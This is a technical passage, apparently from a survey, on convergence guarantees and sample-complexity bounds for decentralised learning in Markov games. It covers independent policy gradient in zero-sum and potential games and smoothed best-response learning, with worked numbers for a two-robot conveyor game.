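An agent can estimate this table with REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays one episode and adds up its rewards to get R. For each entry (s, a), it multiplies R by the number of times it took action a in state s and divides by π_i(a | s). Suppose robot 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 when the belt is stopped. If it plays A twice and B once in that state during an episode with a total reward of 3, its estimates are 3 × 2/0.8 = 7.5 for A and 3 × 1/0.2 = 15 for B.

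A single estimate is mostly noise, but the average over many episodes approaches the true gradient, and the formula does not involve robot 2. If each episode stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, discounting needs no separate term. Dividing by π_i(a | s) makes the estimates erratic for rare actions, so each agent also plays a uniformly random action with probability ρ. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) bounds the variance by 24A²/(ρζ⁴), where A is the agent's number of actions and ζ is the smallest probability that the game stops at any step.

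After each estimate, the agent adds a small multiple of the gradient to its policy table and replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

### When a small gradient means a small gain from deviating

Following a gradient leads to a stationary point, where the gradient gives no direction of further improvement. For many functions such a point can be poor, but a property called gradient dominance rules this out for an agent whose partners hold their policies fixed.

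Let d^π(s) be the share of discounted time that the game spends in state s under the joint policy π. If agent i replaces π_i with its best reply π_i*, and π* is the resulting joint policy, its gain is exactly

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d^π*(s) Σ_a [π_i*(a | s) − π_i(a | s)] Q_i(s, a),

where Q_i is the agent's Q-function under the current policies. The gain that the gradient predicts for the same change is identical except that d^π(s) replaces d^π*(s). The two formulas contain the same improvements in each state and weight them differently, one by where the agent would go after the change and the other by where it goes now. If no state's weight rises by more than a factor M, the true gain is at most M times the largest gain that the gradient predicts. A small gradient therefore means a small gain from deviating, and if this holds for every agent, the Nash gap is small. *Gradient play in stochastic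 games* (2021) uses this argument to prove that the points where independent policy gradient can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria, in any Markov game where every policy visits every state.

The factor M is a distribution mismatch coefficient. If the current policy reaches a state one time in a million, the gradient for that state is tiny, and the agent may hardly correct a bad action there. That action could matter later if a change elsewhere in the policy makes the state common. Many papers compare d^π(s) with μ(s), the probability that the game starts in s, because d^π(s) is always at least (1 − γ)μ(s). The coefficient is then D, the largest value of d^π(s)/μ(s) over all states and policies, and the comparison adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound. If the conveyor belt is equally likely to start running or stopped, and γ = 0.9, each state's weight lies between 0.14 and 0.86 whatever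 the robots do, so D = 0.86/0.5 = 1.72. If some policy can reach a state that is never a starting state, D is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing.

### Zero-sum games with one slow player

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The conveyor game is zero-sum, up to a constant, when robot 2 wants the belt to stop. Gradient dominance holds for each robot separately, but with equal step sizes the policies can still circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, even in a game with one state. Averaging past policies solves this problem in the one-state case. With several states, the argument for averaging fails because a player's loss is no longer a convex function of its policy.

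Daskalakis and colleagues give the players unequal step sizes. The fast player adapts quickly enough to stay close to a best reply, so the slow player descends its worst-case loss, F(x) = max_y V(x, y). Here x is the slow player's policy, y is the fast player's, and V is the slow player's loss and the fast player's reward. Gradient dominance ensures that the slow player does not get stuck at a poor policy and that the fast player finds a nearly best reply. F has kinks where the best reply changes, so the proof tracks a smoothed version.

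An asymptotic proof can let the ratio of the step sizes go to zero, which makes the fast player's reply exact in the limit. The finite-sample proof keeps the ratio fixed and bounds how far the fast player lags behind. The result was the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games. The number of episodes that suffices is of order

A^10.75 S^1.25 C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 ζ^48.5),

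where A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions and S is the number of states. C is a mismatch coefficient that covers only the states reached when at least one player best-responds. This is a milder requirement than covering every pair of policies. The paper includes a five-state game in which C is finite although the coefficient over all pairs is infinite.

With two states, two actions, ε = ζ = 0.1 and C = 1, its smallest possible value, the formula gives about 4 × 10^64 episodes, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding step sizes differ by a factor of about 10^23. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents and expected that others could improve them.

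The guarantee applies only to the slow player's policies, averaged over the run, so a policy drawn at random from that player's history has an expected shortfall of at most ε. The fast player has no such guarantee, because its policy is a good reply to the current opponent and may be easy to exploit. If robot 1 leans slightly towards A, a fast robot 2 will settle on always playing B, and robot 1 could then do better by switching to B. To obtain good policies for both, the players can run the procedure again with their roles exchanged, which doubles the data and computation needed.

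Unequal step sizes are a form of implicit coordination, because the players must agree beforehand which of them is slow. If two companies each build one player and both choose the fast setting, the step sizes are equal and the theorem no longer applies. Daskalakis and colleagues call a method strongly independent if it needs no such agreement, and they left open whether a policy gradient method of this kind can have a guarantee. Extragradient, where each player takes a trial step before the real one, converged with equal step sizes in their experiments. But the standard condition for proving convergence fails even in a game with one state and two actions per player.

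### Potential games turn many learners into one

In a Markov potential game, one function of the joint policy records every agent's incentives. For any state, any agent i and any change in its policy alone, a potential function Φ satisfies

Φ(π_i′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π_i, π₋ᵢ) = V_i(π_i′, π₋ᵢ) − V_i(π_i, π₋ᵢ).

When one agent deviates, the potential Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's value. If all agents receive the same reward, as in the ordinary conveyor game, Φ is their common value.

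The Markov potential condition is restrictive outside shared-reward games. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which one agent earns 2 in the first state and the other earns 2 in the second, whatever they do. The game stays in its current state if their actions match and switches if they differ. Each state on its own is a potential game, since actions don't affect the immediate reward. But the agents are in direct conflict over which state comes next, and the whole game has no potential. A game does have a potential if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect the transitions.

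When only agent i changes its policy, the potential Φ and agent i's value change by the same amount, so their gradients with respect to π_i are identical. Each agent also maps its updated policy back to valid probabilities independently of the others. Simultaneous independent steps are therefore the same as one gradient step on Φ by a single learner that controls every policy.

The simultaneous best replies of the previous section could make two robots swap policies for ever, but small gradient steps cannot. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the gradient of Φ changes by at most β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ times the size of any change in the joint policy, where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions any agent has. With a step size of 1/β, every update raises Φ even though all agents move at once. Trust-region methods, which Jiang and colleagues describe, also cap how far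 a policy may move in one update.

This argument yields a rate because each part of it is quantitative. While the Nash gap exceeds ε, gradient dominance keeps the gradient above a known size, so each update raises Φ by at least (1 − γ)⁵ε²/(16nγD²SA). The potential can rise by at most some total Φ_max, so the number of updates needed is at most

T = 16nγD²SAΦ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²).

The gap between Φ and its maximum is thus a Lyapunov function. It shrinks as learning proceeds, by at least a known amount at each step while the agents are far from equilibrium.

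In an ordinal potential game, the potential Φ matches the direction of each agent's gain but not its size. Policy gradient still converges if Φ is differentiable, but Leonardos and colleagues could not bound how quickly the gradient of Φ changes. Without that bound, β, they have no safe step size or minimum increase in Φ per update, so their guarantee is only asymptotic.

### The count for two robots

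The conveyor game with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 gives the following values.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Constants in the proof | 16 |
| nγA | Interference between simultaneous steps | 3.6 |
| D² | Distribution mismatch, squared | 2.96 |
| S | Conversion of the gradient's length into a gain over all states | 2 |
| Φ_max | The most the potential can rise, from 1.4 to 8.6 | 7.2 |
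| 1/(1 − γ)⁵ | Three powers from β and two from gradient dominance | 100,000 |
| 1/ε² | The gain per update shrinks with the square of the gap | 100 |

The product is about 2.5 × 10^10 updates, each with an exact gradient. If both robots start by choosing A and B equally often, a direct calculation with the same step size shows that they always play A after roughly 5,000 updates. The bound is much larger because it has to allow for the worst starting point and the slowest possible improvement. It also guarantees only that some policy during the run is within ε of equilibrium, and an agent cannot tell from the theorem which policy that is.

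In an experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, eight agents chose among four facilities in a two-state game, where crowding one facility moved everyone to the worse state. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's step size is about 10^−8. The agents used 10^−4, about ten thousand times larger, and reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs. At 10^−3, they no longer converged reliably.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, reduced the dependence on mismatch by changing the update. The ordinary gradient multiplies each Q-value by d^π(s), so learning is slow in rarely visited states. Their agents drop that factor and step directly along the Q-values. This is no longer a gradient step on Φ, so they had to prove separately that simultaneous updates still increase Φ. For games with a shared reward, the number of updates is of order κAn/((1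 − γ)⁴ε²). The coefficient κ compares every policy's visits with the most favourable reference distribution instead of the actual starting distribution, so it is never larger than the number of states. For the conveyor game, the formula gives about seven million updates, up to a constant factor. For general potential games, they prove one bound that scales with 1/ε² and the fourth power of a mismatch coefficient, and another that scales with 1/ε⁴ and κ². Whether a single bound can combine the better parts of both is an open question.

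### The price of estimating the gradient

In practice, agents have to estimate their gradients, and each update makes earlier data out of date. *Gradient play in stochastic games* analyses a method in which all agents hold their policies fixed for a long block of steps. Each agent uses data from the block to estimate the transitions and rewards of its induced Markov decision process, then calculates its gradient from those estimates, takes a gradient step and discards the data. Using the same blocks is a form of implicit coordination, like the exploration phases of decentralised Q-learning.

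The number of updates still grows as 1/ε², but each block needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. Two of these four powers come from averaging the noise. The other two come from exploration, because the theorem sets the rate of random actions in proportion to ε, so the rarest action becomes rarer as ε shrinks. The total number of samples is of order n/ε⁶ times a polynomial in the other quantities. Halving the error therefore requires 64 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for a single Q-learner in a fixed environment.

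For the conveyor game with ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent failure probability, the theorem's explicit constants give about 5.6 × 10^11 updates of 1.3 × 10^26 steps each, or roughly 8 × 10^37 steps in total. The mismatch coefficient M, here 0.86/0.14 or about 6.1, enters to the sixth power and so contributes a factor of about 54,000.

Leonardos and colleagues also obtain 1/ε⁶, using REINFORCE estimates. Their count has a factor of 1 − γ in the numerator, so with everything else fixed it falls as the horizon lengthens. This is hard to reconcile with their exact-gradient count, which grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so the explicit formula in *Gradient play in stochastic games* is safer to rely on.

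Ding and colleagues improved the sample bound to 1/ε⁵, with about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε³ samples per update. Their result also covers very large state spaces if each agent's Q-function is always a weighted sum of d known features, because the agents then estimate d weights instead of a table entry for every state.

| Result | Game | Samples as a function of ε | Power of the mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
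| Daskalakis and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | 1/ε^12.5 | 17.5 |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Potential | 1/ε⁶ | 4 |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | Potential | 1/ε⁶ | 6 |
| Ding and colleagues | Potential, with features | 1/ε⁵ | 6 |

The coefficients have different definitions, so the last column shows how sensitive each bound is and does not rank the methods.

### An equilibrium can be a poor team policy

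All the bounds for potential games count the samples needed to reach some Nash equilibrium. Suppose two robots play a game with one state and a shared reward:

| | Robot 2 plays A | Robot 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 plays A | 10 | −100 |
| Robot 1 plays B | −100 | 1 |

Both joint policies on the diagonal are equilibria. If robot 2 plays A with probability q, robot 1 expects 110q − 100 from A and 1 − 101q from B, so it prefers B whenever q is below 101/211, or about 0.48. If both robots start by playing A with probability 0.45, each shifts towards B and they settle on a reward of 1 instead of the possible 10. The Nash gap there is zero and the potential has a local maximum, so a smaller ε or more samples would not move them.

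*Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that, in potential games where the potential is not constant, every strict equilibrium is a local maximum of the potential. An equilibrium is strict if any agent that deviates from it does worse. Equilibria in which every agent mixes over all its actions are saddle points, from which the potential can still rise. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start.

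A single learner that controls the joint policy finds the best one, because with one learner gradient dominance leaves no suboptimal local maxima. However, it needs a table over joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Independent learners solve a much smaller problem, but with a weaker goal.

Outside potential games, the same paper proves convergence only when the agents start close enough to a strict equilibrium, which gradient steps then reach exactly in a finite number of updates. For the equilibrium of the conveyor game in which both robots always play A, the theorem applies only if each robot initially plays B with probability at most about four in a million. The robots also reach this equilibrium from equal probabilities, so the true region of convergence is far larger, but in a general game the theorem guarantees convergence only within the smaller region.

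### Games that are only nearly potential

Few games with differing rewards have an exact potential, so recent work studies games with an approximate one. In a Markov α-potential game, when one agent deviates, its change in value may differ from the change in the potential Φ by up to α. At a maximum of Φ, no agent can therefore gain more than α by deviating. Etesami (2026) summarises progress on these games in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*. Guo and colleagues (2025) bounded the average Nash gap of projected gradient ascent when agents know their exact Q-functions. An earlier 2026 paper by Etesami gave finite-time bounds for agents that learn from one sample per step along a continuing trajectory.

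*Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) applies a similar idea to every finite Markov game. When one agent changes its policy, the change in the near-potential function Φ can differ from the change in that agent's value by at most κ times the size of the policy change, which also bounds the error in the gradient of Φ. (This κ is unrelated to the mismatch coefficient above.) Every game has such a function, since Φ = 0 works if κ is large enough. Each agent updates a Q-table quickly and moves its policy slowly towards the action that currently looks best. Because each agent learns on both timescales, no agent has to be assigned the slow role.

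They prove that the policies converge, with probability 1, to a region where Φ is at least as high as at the worst Z(κ + λ)-approximate equilibrium. Here λ is a small margin for exploration, and Z grows with the number of agents, the number of states and the mismatch coefficient. In the conveyor game, Z is at least 69. A game of that size with rewards between 0 and 1 has values between 0 and 10, so the region contains every joint policy once κ + λ exceeds about 0.15.

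Part of the proof does give a rate. Under an idealised differential equation for the policies, the potential rises at a known rate whenever the Nash gap is larger than Z(κ + λ). The proof loses this rate when it links the equation to the learning algorithm, because it uses a limit theorem in which the policy's step size becomes vanishingly small relative to the Q-table's, so that the Q-estimates become exact. A finite-sample version would have to bound the error in the Q-table while the policy is still changing, as Daskalakis and colleagues did for the fast player in zero-sum games.

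### Agents with their own state chains

Etesami's main result replaces assumptions about rewards with one about transitions. Each agent has its own state, which depends only on that agent's previous state and action, while its reward may depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, robots may move independently but compete for the same charging points. Each agent sees only its own state, action and reward, which is less than a decentralised learner usually sees, and does not know its own transition probabilities.

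Because of this independence, the long-run frequency of any combination of the agents' states and actions is the product of the agents' separate frequencies. If the others' policies are fixed, an agent's long-run average reward is therefore linear in how often it takes each action in each of its own states. The agents update after every step, without shared episodes or phases. Up to logarithmic factors, their average regret over T steps falls as 1/√T, so play comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². The other factors in that number depend on how long each agent takes to cover its own states. With ten agents and ten local states each, an agent has to cover ten states instead of ten billion joint states.

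The finite-time guarantee does not extend to Nash equilibria, because these are hard to compute even in one-state games with arbitrary rewards. Etesami proves that the last iterate converges asymptotically to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only under an additional stability condition.

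## Smoothed best-response learning in zero-sum games

The zero-sum guarantee of Daskalakis and colleagues requires the players to agree beforehand which of them learns slowly. Smoothed best-response learning needs no such agreement, because both players follow the same rule with the same step sizes. Each player updates its policy more slowly than its estimates of its actions' payoffs. Leslie and Collins proposed the rule for one-state games in 2003 and proved that it converges. A finite-sample bound followed twenty years later. The bound on the number of samples needed to get within ε of a Nash equilibrium was exponential in 1/ε, until adding a small amount of random exploration made it polynomial.

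### The algorithm in a one-state game

Each player keeps a payoff estimate q(a) for each of its own actions, starting at zero, and a policy π, starting with equal probabilities. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. At every step, each player does the following:

1. It calculates a softmax reply to its estimates, σ(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(b)/τ), with the sum over all its actions b.
2. It moves its policy a small step towards that reply: π ← π + β(σ − π).
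3. It draws an action a from π and receives a reward r.
4. It updates the estimate for that action only: q(a) ← q(a) + α(r − q(a)).

The temperature τ controls how sharply the reply favours the action with the higher estimate. With two actions and τ = 0.1, an action whose estimate is higher by 0.1 gets 73 per cent of the probability, and one whose estimate is higher by 0.5 gets 99.3 per cent. The softmax reply changes gradually as the estimates cross, whereas an exact best reply would jump from one action to the other. It also gives every action some probability, so every estimate keeps receiving data.

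Each q(a) tracks the expected reward of action a against the opponent's policy, but it lags because the opponent is learning too. Timescale separation reduces this lag by making the policy step β much smaller than the estimate step α, so that each player's opponent looks almost fixed.

### The smoothing bias

In a one-state, zero-sum version of the conveyor game, robot 1 earns 0.9 if both robots play A, 0.6 if both play B and 0.1 if they differ, and robot 2 loses the same amount. At the Nash equilibrium, each robot plays A with probability 5/13, or about 0.385.

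Smoothed best-response learning aims at a point slightly different from a Nash equilibrium, called the Nash distribution or quantal response equilibrium, where each policy is the softmax reply to the other. With τ = 0.1, robot 1 plays A with probability 0.428 at this point and robot 2 with probability 0.362. Robot 1 could gain about 0.012 by deviating and robot 2 about 0.020. The Nash gap, the sum of these gains, is therefore about 0.033, and more samples do not reduce it.

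The proofs measure progress with a regularised Nash gap, in which each player's payoff includes a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy is a measure of randomness, at most log m for m actions. The regularised gap is zero exactly at the Nash distribution, and it is related to the ordinary gap by

Nash gap ≤ regularised gap + 2τ log m.

The last term is the smoothing bias. For two actions and τ = 0.1, it is 0.14, about four times the actual gap in the example.

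### Value iteration for games with several states

Shapley's minimax value iteration reduces a Markov game to a series of one-state games. A guess v(s) for the value of each state defines a one-state game at that state, where the payoff for a joint action is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected v at the next state. The values of these games become the next guess, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

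The method needs the transition probabilities and both players' actions, so *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines it with smoothed best-response learning. For every state, each player keeps payoff estimates q(s, a), a policy and its own value v(s). For K steps, the player holds v fixed and runs the one-state algorithm in every state, using r + γv(s′) in place of the reward. It then replaces v(s) with the average of q(s, a) under its current policy and starts the next round from the state where the last one ended. After T rounds, the players have used TK steps along a single trajectory.

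The players exchange nothing, and the researchers describe the learning as independent. However, the theorem assumes that both players refresh v at the same time, which is implicit coordination, like the exploration phases in decentralised Q-learning. The one-state algorithm does not need a shared schedule.

### Why the limit proofs give no rate

Leslie and Collins required the ratio β/α to go to zero as learning proceeds. As in the proof of Maheshwari and colleagues, the payoff estimates become exact in the limit, and the policies follow a differential equation along which the regularised gap falls steadily. This argument does not bound how far the estimates lag behind after a given number of steps.

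Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, extended this type of argument to games with several states. Their players play the softmax reply directly and, instead of using rounds, update their values v more slowly than their payoff estimates. Each player divides the update to a payoff estimate by the probability of the action it took, so that estimates for rare and common actions move at the same average rate. The players need not know that the game is zero-sum or that an opponent exists, so the method is strongly independent in the sense of Daskalakis and colleagues.

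If the temperature falls to a positive limit, the theorem bounds the eventual error in the values by a multiple of that limit. The multiple can be large. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a final temperature of 0.1, the bound is at least 29, although every value lies between −10 and 10. If the temperature goes to zero, the values converge exactly, provided the game keeps reaching every state whatever the players do. The guarantee for policies applies to a weighted average of past policies, not to the last iterate.

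The theorem uses limits that a real run may not come close to reaching, as the step sizes in their simulation show. After c visits to a state, the estimate step was 1/c^0.9 and the value step 1/c, so the ratio of the value step to the estimate step was 1/c^0.1. This ratio is still 0.25 after a million visits and takes 10^20 visits to reach 0.01. In the version with a vanishing temperature, the temperature started at 0.07 and fell with the logarithm of c, so halving it would take about 10^98 visits. The value estimates still came close to their equilibrium values in 20 runs on a game with five states, three actions and γ = 0.6, so convergence in the simulation did not depend on reaching the theorem's limits.

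Another obstacle to proving a convergence rate is that each player keeps its own value estimates. At equilibrium v₁(s) + v₂(s) = 0, but during learning the estimates need not sum to zero. Suppose they sum to 1 in the running state and to 0 in the stopped state, with γ = 0.9. In the conveyor game, the two players' estimated payoffs then sum to 0.81 if both play A, to 0.54 if both play B and to 0.09 if they differ. The players therefore seem to share an interest in matching, and the standard argument for zero-sum games no longer applies.

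Sayin and colleagues handled this mismatch with a Lyapunov function truncated at zero. The function can reach zero while the players are still away from equilibrium by an amount that depends on the mismatch, and from then on it gives no further information. They showed that the mismatch disappears in the limit, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in their conference version that the truncated function gives no explicit rate at which this happens.

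### Two errors that shrink together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues keep the ratio c = β/α constant. The estimates then never become exact, so the proof has to follow two errors at once. Let G be the expected regularised gap and E the expected squared error of the payoff estimates, summed over both players. Let ℓ be the smallest probability that either policy ever gives to an action. For one-state games, they prove that after each step

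G_next ≤ (1 − β/2)G + (ℓα/4)E + 2Bβ²,

E_next ≤ (1 − ℓα/2)E + (β/4)G + 16α²,

where B = τ/ℓ + m²/τ and m is the larger number of actions. These are coupled Lyapunov drift inequalities. Each error shrinks by a known proportion, but the other error and the noise push it back up. The estimates improve at a rate of only ℓα because a player learns about an action only when it plays it.

Neither inequality is enough alone. Added together, they work, because the contribution of G to E uses up only half the shrinkage of G, and the same holds in the other direction. If β ≤ ℓα, then

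(G + E)_next ≤ (1 − β/4)(G + E) + 2Bβ² + 16α².

After K of these steps, the error consists of a starting term that decays as (1 − β/4)^K and a constant noise level of 8Bβ + 64α/c. To reach a regularised gap of ε, the players choose step sizes small enough to bring the noise below ε, then run until the starting term is also small.

The number of samples grows as 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of the usual 1/ε², because the regularised gap is quadratic near its minimum. A policy error of size x adds only about x² to the gap, so x² can be about ε. Averaging noisy samples to reach that policy error takes about 1/x² samples, or about 1/ε. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain, payoffs are linear in each player's policy, so the estimates q are efficient estimates of the gradient.

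### The exponential behind 1/ε

The constant in front of 1/ε depends on the temperature through the exploration floor ℓ. Payoff estimates lie between −1 and 1, so they can differ by at most 2, and the softmax reply gives every action a probability of at least

ℓ = 1/((m − 1)exp(2/τ) + 1).

The floor ℓ limits the step-size ratio c. The proof requires c ≤ τℓ³/32, along with a milder condition. One factor of ℓ appears because rare actions supply little data. The other two come from the entropy term, whose slope changes very quickly near zero probability, so a small estimation error can have a large effect on the regularised gap. The step count contains 1/c² because a small c raises the noise level α/c and also slows the policy for any given α.

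For two actions and τ = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing bias | 2τ log 2 | 0.14 |
| Smallest action probability | 1/(e^20 + 1) | 2 × 10^−9 |
| Largest permitted ratio β/α | τℓ³/32 | 3 × 10^−29 |
| Steps for a regularised gap of 0.1 | 768 log(3B₀/ε)/(εc²) | 6 × 10^61 |

B₀, about 8, bounds the starting error. If the estimates moved 1 per cent of the way towards each new reward, the policy could move only 3 × 10^−31 of the way towards its smoothed best response. After the 6 × 10^61 steps, the bound on the Nash gap is still 0.24, which is the sum of the regularised gap and the bias.

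A smaller Nash gap needs a lower temperature, which lowers the floor exponentially. For a gap of 0.1, the proof sets τ to about 0.036, so the floor falls to about 8 × 10^−25 and the number of steps rises to about 2 × 10^155. A gap of 0.05 takes more than 10^300 steps. The 1/ε figure is therefore correct for reaching the Nash distribution at a fixed temperature, but not for approaching a Nash equilibrium.

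The March 2023 preprint by Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported sample complexities of 1/ε for one-state games and 1/ε² for Markov games, "up to a smoothing bias". The later conference version gives the same 1/ε result for the Nash distribution, but notes that reaching a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples. It lists removing the exponential as future work.

The floor on action probabilities is a worst-case bound. In the zero-sum conveyor game, the estimates can differ by at most 0.9, so at τ = 0.1 no action's probability falls below about 10^−4. Substituting this value reduces the 6 × 10^61 steps to about 10^33. Near the Nash distribution, each robot plays each action more than a third of the time, so the actual lag is even smaller.

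### Polynomial bounds

In *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024, revised June 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ by mixing the softmax reply with a uniformly random choice, which gets a weight equal to the temperature τ. Each of the m actions then has probability at least τ/m, so this lower bound shrinks in proportion to τ instead of exponentially in 1/τ.

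The price is a larger bias. The bound on the Nash gap now contains the term 18τm, which is 3.6 for two actions and τ = 0.1, when no gap can exceed 4. The temperature therefore has to be very low, and the proof sets the parameters in a chain:

- The temperature τ is proportional to ε, to limit the bias.
- The estimate step α is proportional to ε²τ³, and so to ε⁵, to limit the noise.
- The policy step β is proportional to εατ², and so to ε⁸, to limit the lag in the estimates.

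The policy needs about 1/β steps to move, up to a logarithmic factor, so the number of samples is of order m^11/ε⁸. For two actions and ε = 0.1, the explicit constants give τ ≈ 0.0006, β ≈ 1.6 × 10^−28 and about 9 × 10^29 steps, which is far below 2 × 10^155 but still too many for any experiment. Halving ε now multiplies the count by about 256. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) had obtained the same exponent on ε for one-state games with mirror descent, a different kind of policy update.

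Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, avoided the exponential without added exploration. They analysed the softmax reply and obtained a bound of order 1/ε^(8+ν), where ν can be any positive number but the constants grow as it shrinks. Their players divide each estimate step by the probability of the action, as in the algorithm of Sayin and colleagues. This removes the slow learning about rare actions but makes the estimates for those actions much noisier as their probabilities approach zero.

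Faizal and colleagues control that noise by starting from uniform policies and tracking how quickly a probability can fall. Since π ← (1 − β)π + βσ, each step leaves every probability at no less than 1 − β times its previous value. With a constant β, reducing the starting error a thousandfold takes about 6.9/β steps, during which a probability that began at 0.5 cannot fall below about 0.0005. This floor does not depend on the temperature. The exponential floor in the 2023 proof holds for runs of any length, but players who stop once the error is small enough do not need so strong a guarantee.

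The same paper bounds the number of steps at about 1/ε² for a version in which the players know the payoffs and see each other's policies. In this analysis, the increase from 1/ε² to 1/ε^(8+ν) comes from having each player learn only from its own payoffs.

### Four errors in a Markov game

With several states, the proof has to follow four errors. They have the following sources:

| Error | What it measures | What reduces it | What adds to it |
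|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff estimates | Squared distance from the correct payoffs against the opponent's current policy | New rewards | Policy changes, sampling noise |
| Policies | Largest regularised gap over the one-state games | Steps towards the softmax reply | Errors in the estimates, mismatch of values |
| Mismatch | Largest absolute value of v₁(s) + v₂(s) | Each round of value iteration | Errors in the estimates |
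| Values | Distance of v₁ and v₂ from the equilibrium values | Each round of value iteration | All the other errors and the smoothing bias |

Sayin and colleagues had no rate for the mismatch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues obtain one by treating the mismatch as a Lyapunov function in its own right. If the payoff estimates are exact at the end of a round, the rewards cancel when each player averages its estimates under its policy, and v₁(s) + v₂(s) becomes γ times the expected old mismatch at the next state. Each round therefore multiplies the mismatch by at most γ, apart from an error that the proof bounds by twice the square root of the squared estimation error.

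The samples are also harder to analyse than in a one-state game, where each reward is an unbiased sample under the current policies. In a Markov game, the current state depends on the changing policies used at all earlier steps, which produces time-inhomogeneous Markovian noise. The proof uses a short window of past steps, long enough for the state to become nearly independent of where it started but short enough for the policies to have barely changed, so the players behave almost as if their policies were fixed.

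In the conveyor game, the chance that the belt runs is always between 0.1 and 0.9, so the influence of an earlier state shrinks by at least a fifth per step. After about 290 steps it is below 10^−28. With β = 10^−28, each policy moves by less than 10^−25 in that time. In general, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so the noise from correlated states adds logarithmic factors to the bound and does not change its exponent.

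The four inequalities still depend on one another. Adding the inequalities for the estimates and policies, as in the one-state proof, shows that both errors are at most a constant times the squared mismatch, plus terms that vanish as K grows. This is too weak because, if γ = 0.9 and the square root of the estimation error could be 0.2 times the mismatch, the mismatch could be multiplied by 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3 in each round, and the bound would grow without limit.

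The researchers therefore substitute the rough bound for the policies back into the inequality for the estimates. Policy errors enter that inequality multiplied by β, while the estimates improve in proportion to α, so the new bound on the squared estimation error contains the factor c = β/α. If c is small enough to reduce 0.2 to 0.02, the mismatch is multiplied by at most 0.94 each round and shrinks to the noise level. The bound on the mismatch then gives bounds on the estimates and policies, and finally on the values.

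### The bounds for Markov games

With the softmax reply alone, the transient error falls roughly as 1/√K, which gives the 1/ε² in the preprint. This rate is slower than the 1/K of the one-state game because the mismatch depends on the square root of the squared estimation error. Value iteration itself needs relatively few rounds. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, its term in the bound falls below 0.1 after about 370 rounds, ignoring a constant factor.

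The exponentially small floor on action probabilities is lower than in a one-state game because estimates can now differ by 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the floor is about 10^−87 instead of 2 × 10^−9. The bias is also larger, because an error in each round feeds into the next. For two actions, the constants in the proof give a bias of about 1,700τ. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a temperature of about 6 × 10^−5, which lowers the floor to around 10^−149,000.

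With exploration added, Chen, Zhang and colleagues also obtain a bound of order 1/ε⁸ for Markov games, and it holds for the last iterates of both players. The bound for independent policy gradient was of order 1/ε^12.5 and covered only the slow player's averaged policies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' bound grows much faster with the horizon 1/(1 − γ) than with 1/ε. Setting each term of the theorem's bound to ε gives a round length proportional to 1/(1 − γ)^27, whereas the bound for a single Q-learner in a fixed environment grows as 1/(1 − γ)^4. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the factors in ε and γ alone give 10^35 steps per round.

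| Result | Game | Target | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | Markov | Near or exact equilibrium, for averaged policies | No bound |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | One state | Nash distribution, last iterate | 1/ε, with a constant exponential in 1/τ |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | One state | Nash equilibrium, last iterate | Exponential in 1/ε |
| Faizal and colleagues | One state | Nash equilibrium, last iterate | 1/ε^(8+ν) |
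| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 version | One state and Markov | Nash equilibrium, last iterate | 1/ε⁸ |

The 2026 version also makes a stronger assumption about coverage, requiring that under every pair of deterministic policies, the game can get from any state to any other and does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. The conference version required this of only one joint policy. The softmax policies give every action some probability, so they inherit that policy's coverage, but very weakly. The bound on the mixing time contains the factor 1/ℓ² even if one step is enough to reach any state. For γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, this factor is about 5 × 10^173. The conveyor game satisfies the stronger assumption, which gives a mixing time that does not depend on ℓ.

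The step sizes in the polynomial bound depend on the target accuracy and on the smallest long-run share of time that any pair of policies spends in any state. As with the separation in decentralised Q-learning, a designer who knows something about the game has to supply this share.

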